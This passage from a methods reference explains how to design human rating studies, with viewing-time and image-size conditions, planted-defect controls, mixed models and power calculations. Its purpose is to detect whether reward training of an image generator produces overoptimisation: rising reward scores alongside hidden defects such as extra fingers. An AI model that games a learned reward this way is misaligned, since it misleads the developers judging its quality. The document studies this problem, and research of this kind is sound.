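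### Varying time and size separately

If the casual raters see thumbnails for one second and the careful raters see large images for 20 seconds, a growing gap could come from either difference. A preliminary study can separate them with four groups:

| Viewing time | Image size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Thumbnail | The full casual condition |
| 1 second | Full size | Compared with the full careful condition, shows the effect of time |
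| 20 seconds | Thumbnail | Compared with the full careful condition, shows the effect of size |
| 20 seconds | Full size | The full careful condition |

The effects of viewing time and image size may depend on each other. Extra time is of little use when a thumbnail is too blurred to show that a hand has six fingers, and a large image helps less if it disappears before the rater looks at the hand. Two checkpoints would be enough for this preliminary study, one from before training and one from after the peak of the unused score. The main study could then test all five checkpoints under the full casual and full careful conditions.

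In every group, a noise mask should replace the image before the rating scale appears, so that everyone answers from memory. The 20-second viewing time should be fixed, because people who choose how long to look often stop after two or three seconds.

### Asking the same question

Both groups must answer the same question on the same scale, because wording can change ratings considerably. In a pilot for *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, annotators either rated an image's quality from "very poor" to "very good" or judged whether it looked AI-generated or real, with a specific description for each of five answers. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.18 on the general quality question and 0.39 on the one with specific descriptions.

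A study of how much people like the images has to ask about liking, preferably with a label on every point of the scale. The more specific question about realism isn't automatically better, because realism and quality are different.

One overall rating is probably better than several detailed ones. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of disability organisations rated AI images of people like their members. They could not consistently separate how well an image represented the community from how well the generator had drawn it, so the researchers asked for a single score.

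An overall rating can fail to reflect missing objects. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had people judge pairs of images on several qualities. Overall preference was strongly related to aesthetics, artifacts and anatomy, but not to whether the requested objects were present. If missing objects matter, a separate group of raters should answer a question about them.

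### Control images

Four kinds of control image deal with different rival explanations:

| Control | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs of similar subjects | How time and size affect ratings when there are no generated defects |
| Outputs from before reward training | How large the gap was at the start |
| Photographs with several strengths of obvious damage, such as a green cast | Whether hurried raters use less of the scale |
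| Clean and altered copies of the same image | Whether careful raters notice more, and how much it affects their ratings |

For the last kind, the researcher has to plant defects. Parthasarathy and colleagues did something similar when they rendered 50,000 figures from a 3D model of the human body, half with normal joints and half with joints positioned outside the normal range. A human evaluator classified 78.2% of a sample correctly, while the best AI model, which they had trained for the task, reached 57.6%. A person can therefore misjudge a fair number of figures even when half are distorted and the only task is to spot them.

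Rendered figures look unlike a generator's usual output, so a rating study could instead edit a clean generated image to give someone a sixth finger. Each rater would see only one of the two copies. The planted defect's contribution to the gap is

(clean − altered, careful raters) − (clean − altered, casual raters).

If the planted extra finger lowers careful ratings by 1.0 points and casual ratings by 0.2, it widens the gap between them by 0.8. If the gap then grew by 0.4 during training, that is about what we would expect if half the images had gained such a defect. If the planted defect lowers both ratings equally, the two conditions are too similar to reveal this kind of defect.

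Every rater should see the same proportions of controls and checkpoints, in random order. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) report in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* that listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever the range of quality in the test. A group that saw only good images would therefore give some of them low ratings.

The proportion of defective images also affects whether people report a defect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a tumour in a medical scan. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one. The shift was 1.80 standard deviations, although signs of publication bias suggest that this estimate is too high. People's ability to distinguish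 targets from other items did not change reliably.

People became even more reluctant when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Without such feedback, people in some classification tasks do the opposite and broaden the category as its members become rarer. This makes it hard to predict how raters who saw only early checkpoints, with few defects, would differ from raters who saw only late ones. Mixing the checkpoints and giving no feedback avoids the problem.

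### The rating model

A statistical model can estimate the change in the gap while allowing for differences between images and between raters. Let C be 1 for a casual rating and 0 for a careful one. For an image from checkpoint *t*,

rating = μ + αC + β_t + δ_t C + image + rater + error.

- μ is the average careful rating before reward training.
- α is the gap before reward training.
- β_t is the change in careful ratings between then and checkpoint *t*.
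- δ_t is the change in the gap, called the interaction between condition and checkpoint.
- "Image" and "rater" are offsets for images that everyone likes and for people who give high marks to everything.

Before reward training, β and δ are zero. In the invented example at the start of this reference, μ is 4.3 and α is 0.3. By step 150, β is 0.1 and δ is 1.0, so the model predicts a casual rating of 4.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 5.7, which matches the example's table.

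The interaction, δ, is the test because the other terms absorb changes unrelated to hidden defects. If thumbnails make every image look half a point better, α rises by 0.5 and δ stays the same. If training improves the images equally for both groups, only β changes.

The image and rater offsets are random intercepts. As *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains, treating both people and items as random samples lets researchers generalise beyond the particular people and items studied. The model should also include random slopes, which let the size of an effect vary, because some images' ratings drop more than others' under careful inspection and some raters react more strongly to the late checkpoint. Leaving out this variation makes the estimate of δ look more precise than it is.

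### How many ratings the study needs

Consider two checkpoints and two conditions, which make four cells. If each cell has *n* independent ratings with standard deviation *s*, each cell's mean has a variance of s²/n. The difference in differences combines four such means, so its variance is 4s²/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of D at the usual 5% significance level, D must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. This gives

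n per cell = 4s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / D².

With s = 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and D = 0.3, n is about 502, which makes roughly 2,000 ratings in all. A comparison of two means could detect a difference of the same size with a quarter as many ratings.

| Change in the gap | Independent ratings per cell |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 181 |
| 0.3 | 502 |
| 0.19 | 1,251 |
| 0.06 | 12,544 |

The last two rows use changes that seemed plausible earlier for conditions that differed only in viewing time. Detecting a change of 0.06 points would take about 50,000 ratings, which is a good reason to combine time and size in the main study and to make the careful and casual conditions differ as much as realistic viewing allows.

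Real ratings aren't independent, because each person rates many images and each image receives many ratings. In a balanced design, the fixed offsets cancel. A generous rater is equally generous to both checkpoints, and an attractive image appears in both conditions. The random slopes do not cancel. Let *g* be the standard deviation of the gap between images, and *h* the standard deviation, between raters, of the change from the early checkpoint to the late one. With I images per checkpoint and J raters per condition, the variance of the difference in differences is approximately

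4s²/n + 2g²/I + 2h²/J.

Suppose that g is 0.5 and h is 0.4, and keep s at 1.2. The table compares three designs.

| Images per checkpoint | Raters per condition | Ratings per cell | Smallest change with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 500 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 25 | 1,250 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.30 |

With 50 images and 25 raters, the study has only a 37% chance of detecting a change of 0.3, even though it collects almost exactly the number of ratings that the simple formula requires. Having every rater judge every image barely helps. The larger design works because it spreads the ratings over more images and more people. Each rater judges 10 images from each of the five checkpoints, 50 in total, plus the controls. The full study collects 10,000 ratings of generated images.

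The values of g and h are guesses and should be replaced with estimates from a pilot study. The problem can be serious. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models using real ratings of toxic comments. When they accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of their measures.

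Published rules of thumb vary because they concern different tasks. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people each responding to 40 items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that even with 1,000 items, comparing two models on one common measure required at least 25 raters per item.

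The number of prompts matters even more for the change in careful ratings, because that change compares different images and the image offsets no longer cancel. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* reports in one place that a stable ranking of four generators took more than 100 prompts, and in another that it took more than 500. Checkpoints from the same run are probably more alike than those four generators, so 200 prompts is a modest number.

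### When hurried raters use less of the scale

The gap between casual and careful ratings can grow without any hidden defects if hurried raters avoid strong judgements, as people with poor information tend to do. *Temporal Context affects interval timing at the perceptual level* describes how short exposure or lack of attention pulls estimates towards the average of what people have seen before. This pull can distort people's answers by up to 60% when they reproduce durations.

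Suppose that careful raters report an image's quality *q* accurately, while hurried raters report

m + k(q − m),

where *m* is the rating they drift towards and *k* is the share of the difference that they still express. The gap is then

(1 − k)(m − q).

With k = 0.7 and m = 4, careful and hurried raters both give an image of quality 4 a score of 4. If training lowers the quality to 2, careful raters give it 2 and hurried raters give it 2.6. The gap between their scores grows from 0 to 0.6, twice the change the study was designed to detect, even though the hurried raters noticed every flaw.

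*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* contains figures like this. It compared groups of crowd workers with different qualifications, who rated images from 1 (looks AI-generated) to 5 (looks real).

| Group | Median time per task | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 12 seconds | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Slowest | 25 seconds | 2.65 | 4.58 |
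| Difference | | 1.16 | 0.20 |

The difference between the groups is 0.96 points larger for generated images than for real ones. The slower workers may have noticed flaws that the faster ones missed, but the figures also fit the compression formula almost perfectly, with k = 0.5 and m = 5. The fast workers also agreed with one another much less than the slow ones did (an alpha of 0.11 against 0.53), which the paper says may reflect inattention. The workers were not assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

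Ratings of two kinds of image cannot show whether the fast workers missed subtle flaws or compressed the scale, because a straight line fits any two points. A third kind, such as cartoons, could have distinguished the two explanations, because anyone can tell a cartoon from a photograph at a glance. Workers who missed subtle flaws would still have rated cartoons about 1, while workers who compressed the scale would have rated them about 3.

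In the proposed study, photographs with a green cast do the same job, because the cast is as obvious in a thumbnail as at full size. Imagine that the ratings of these controls come out as follows:

| Strength of green cast | Careful rating | Casual rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Slight | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Strong | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Extreme | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The casual raters compress differences, expressing only 70% of each one. If the last checkpoint gets 2.0 from careful raters and 2.6 from casual ones, compression explains the whole gap. If casual raters give it 3.5, compression explains 0.6 points of the gap and the other 0.9 remain unexplained. The researcher can subtract the gap expected from compression at every checkpoint before testing the interaction. The result has to include the uncertainty from the controls, so a handful of controls won't be enough.

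Compression of this kind cannot make casual ratings rise while careful ratings fall, because when *q* falls, m + k(q − m) also falls, only more slowly. That pattern would therefore be the most convincing result the study could produce.

### Curved scales, floors and ceilings

The same principle applies to other distortions of the scale. The step from 3 to 4 may mean more to raters than the step from 6 to 7. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory research in which the effects of two influences on memory strength add up, but the influences seem to interact when researchers measure the chance of recall, because the relationship between strength and recall is curved.

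*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains which interactions survive a change of scale. Stretching or squeezing the scale can remove an interaction if the lines on a graph of the results do not cross, but not if they cross in a way that reverses the order of the values. Averages over many images can still be misleading. Suppose that casual raters never give a score below 3, and that training makes most images slightly better and a few terrible. The average careful rating could then fall while the average casual rating rises, even if both groups rank all the images in the same order.

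A researcher should therefore look at the full spread of ratings and analyse the data in more than one way. One analysis could treat the ratings as ordinary numbers and another only as ordered categories. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* takes this approach with response times and reports almost the same results for medians, means, logarithms and trimmed means. A δ that is significant in only one analysis is weak evidence.

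Floor and ceiling effects are an extreme case. Casual ratings that start at 6.8 out of 7 have almost no room to rise. Simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods* show that as ratings cluster at either end of the scale, the difference between groups shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval narrows. The groups may then pass a statistical test of equivalence only because the scale can't record the difference between them. The shortest exposure in *HYPE* caused the same problem. A pilot study should check that average ratings stay well inside the scale in every cell. If they don't, the researcher should change the labels or use a longer scale.

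### Defects that become finer

Better generators may make smaller mistakes, so raters in a careful condition that exposed one generator's defects could miss those of the next. The gap between casual and careful ratings would then shrink because the careful raters had stopped noticing the defects, and the generator would seem to have improved.

Planted defects can show the smallest flaw that careful raters detect. The researcher could make the extra finger in several sizes, down to one that specialists can find only by enlarging the image. If careful raters react to fingers that span 0.2 degrees but not to ones that span 0.1, an unchanged gap between casual and careful ratings doesn't rule out flaws of the smaller size. The planted defects should also resemble the current generator's errors, so someone has to examine its recent outputs closely and update the set for each new study.

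Viewing conditions must stay the same across all checkpoints within a study. If outputs from late checkpoints were shown on a larger display because their flaws were harder to see, the larger display would itself change the gap between casual and careful ratings.

### When rating turns into fault-finding

People who look at an image for 20 seconds, knowing they must judge it, may start searching for something to criticise. Ofir and Simonson (2001), in *In search of negative customer feedback*, found that customers who expected to evaluate a product or service rated it less favourably. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble* reports their explanation that such customers pay more attention to negative information. These customers may also believe that intelligent feedback should include criticism.

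Both groups know that they will rate the images, so this expectation alone does not create a gap between their ratings, but careful raters have more time to act on it. If they deduct the same amount from every image, the deduction cancels when the researcher compares checkpoints. If they deduct more from elaborate images because there is more to criticise, and training makes images more elaborate, the gap grows. The researcher could detect this by including elaborate real photographs, whose ratings should drop as much as those of elaborate generated images.

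Another group could view an image for 20 seconds for a different reason, such as choosing a title, and learn about the rating only afterwards. This would work only for each person's first image, so the group would need many people, but a small version might still be worthwhile. If the gap grew just as much in this group, fault-finding would be an unlikely explanation.

Time pressure can also bias people's answers. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They leaned towards "same" when they had 4 or 2 seconds to answer, but favoured neither answer when they had 8 or 6. If a separate group reports whether each image contains a defect, it therefore needs to see clean images as well as flawed ones. Otherwise, the researcher cannot tell whether hurried raters notice fewer defects or are less willing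 to report them.

### Whether people give the same rating twice

Ratings are weak evidence if the same person would score the same outputs differently later. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, a rater scored some of the images again after six months. The two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several scores fell because the rater noticed a problem on closer inspection, such as an implausible assistive device. The researchers suggest that the rater had become more critical with experience, and may have looked more carefully because there were fewer images the second time.

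This example comes from one person, but it shows how a casual rater can gradually become a careful one. The study should collect ratings of all checkpoints over the same period, in random order, so that raters' growing strictness affects every checkpoint equally.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found larger inconsistencies in ratings of language models. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In one dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on 56% of the pairs of very similar exchanges they rated. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no opinion until they have to produce one to answer a question.

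Unstable individual ratings can still produce stable averages. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, one person's beauty ratings of a set of photographs correlated with other participants' ratings at only 0.40 on average. When the researchers repeatedly split all the ratings into two random halves, the average ratings from each half correlated at 0.976. Random inconsistency therefore mainly increases the number of ratings a study needs.

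Systematic inconsistency is worse because it does not average out. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones did. Casual raters might similarly be less consistent and more lenient.

Each rater could see five or ten images a second time at the end of the session, under the same condition, to check how stable their ratings are. The repeats should not count towards the gap. A low correlation between first and second ratings would show that raters form few stable opinions under that condition, and would limit how much agreement to expect between different people. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant a face looked had a correlation of 0.62 with their own earlier ratings and 0.37 with other people's. Much of the disagreement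 between people there came from stable differences in taste, which more careful viewing would not necessarily remove.

### Which rating should count

Suppose casual raters prefer the last checkpoint and careful raters prefer an earlier one. A developer could reasonably go with the casual raters, because most people who see a generated image will only glance at it. Someone who enjoys a picture for a second and scrolls on may miss little, since viewing time did not affect pleasure in the experiment by Brielmann and colleagues.

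The careful condition is also artificial, because few people study a newsletter illustration for 20 seconds. If people construct preferences when asked for them, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, a long look may give them time to invent objections they would not otherwise have had.

On the other hand, careful raters have all the information that casual raters have and more. Someone who likes a thumbnail will probably change their mind after seeing the fused hand at full size, but someone who has seen the hand is unlikely to forgive it because the thumbnail hides it. Some images also get more than a glance. A customer may print one on a poster, and a single viewer who notices the hand can point it out to everyone else. If the reward model learned from quick votes, it already represents casual opinion, so asking more casual raters adds little.

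Ghafouri and colleagues say a genuine preference stays the same over time, doesn't change when the question is reworded, predicts what people do and fits their related attitudes. The study could apply these tests to both kinds of rating. For instance, people could choose a generated image as their phone's wallpaper, and the study could check whether casual or careful ratings better predict which images they keep for a week. Stability alone would not show which kind of rating reflects a genuine preference, because a rater who never looks at the hands in an image can still give it the same rating every time.

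How much weight each rating deserves depends on how people will use the images. In the simple model described earlier, moving from the second checkpoint to the third raised casual ratings by 0.05 points and lowered careful ones by 0.85. If a share *w* of all views are glances, the average viewer gains only if

0.05w > 0.85(1 − w),

which means that w must exceed about 94%. A social media feed might meet that condition, but a service that sells prints would not. The calculation assumes that a point matters equally to both kinds of viewer, and a developer may think that a customer who has paid for a print deserves more weight.

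Careful ratings have to take priority over casual ones for detecting overoptimisation, because casual ratings cannot reflect a defect that casual raters miss. The developer can accept that a generator is overoptimised and still release it for uses where nobody will notice the defects.

### A decision rule

With five checkpoints, several controls and more than one way to analyse the ratings, a researcher could probably find a comparison to support almost any conclusion. Researchers should therefore publish the rule for interpreting the results before they start collecting data.

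The main comparison could be between the checkpoint where the unused score peaks and the checkpoint the developer plans to release. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest careful rating after seeing the data would exaggerate the later fall, because luck partly determines which checkpoint gets the highest rating. All other comparisons would count as exploratory.

The results would count only if two checks succeed. Planted defects must lower careful ratings more than casual ones, and average ratings must stay away from the ends of the scale. The researcher would then conclude that training has caused overoptimisation with hidden defects if all of the following are true:

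1. The reward-model score is higher at the later checkpoint.
2. The average careful rating is lower, and the 95% confidence interval for the change is entirely below zero.
3. The gap is larger after the correction for compression, and the 95% confidence interval for its growth is entirely above zero.

Requiring both the second and third results makes a false alarm less likely, but it also lowers the chance of detecting real overoptimisation below the 80% calculated for the gap alone.

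Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Either check fails | The study cannot answer the question |
| The gap grows, but careful ratings do not clearly fall | Hidden defects are probably accumulating; further training needs careful ratings at every stage |
| Careful ratings fall, but the gap does not clearly grow | Overoptimisation, with no clear evidence that the defects are hidden |
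| No clear change in either, and the interval for the gap lies between −0.3 and 0.3 | Any growth in the gap is probably smaller than 0.3, for defects that the careful condition can reveal |
| No clear change in either, and the interval is wider | Inconclusive |

In the larger design, the confidence interval extends about 0.21 points on either side of the estimate, so the estimate must be within 0.09 of zero to rule out a change of 0.3. Showing that a generator has no substantial problem therefore requires more raters and images than detecting a large one.

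The developer should also fix the value of *w* before seeing the ratings, based on how customers will use the images, and then release the checkpoint with the highest weighted average of casual and careful ratings. Otherwise, if the careful ratings turn out to be bad, the developer may be tempted to discount them by deciding that most people only glance at the images.
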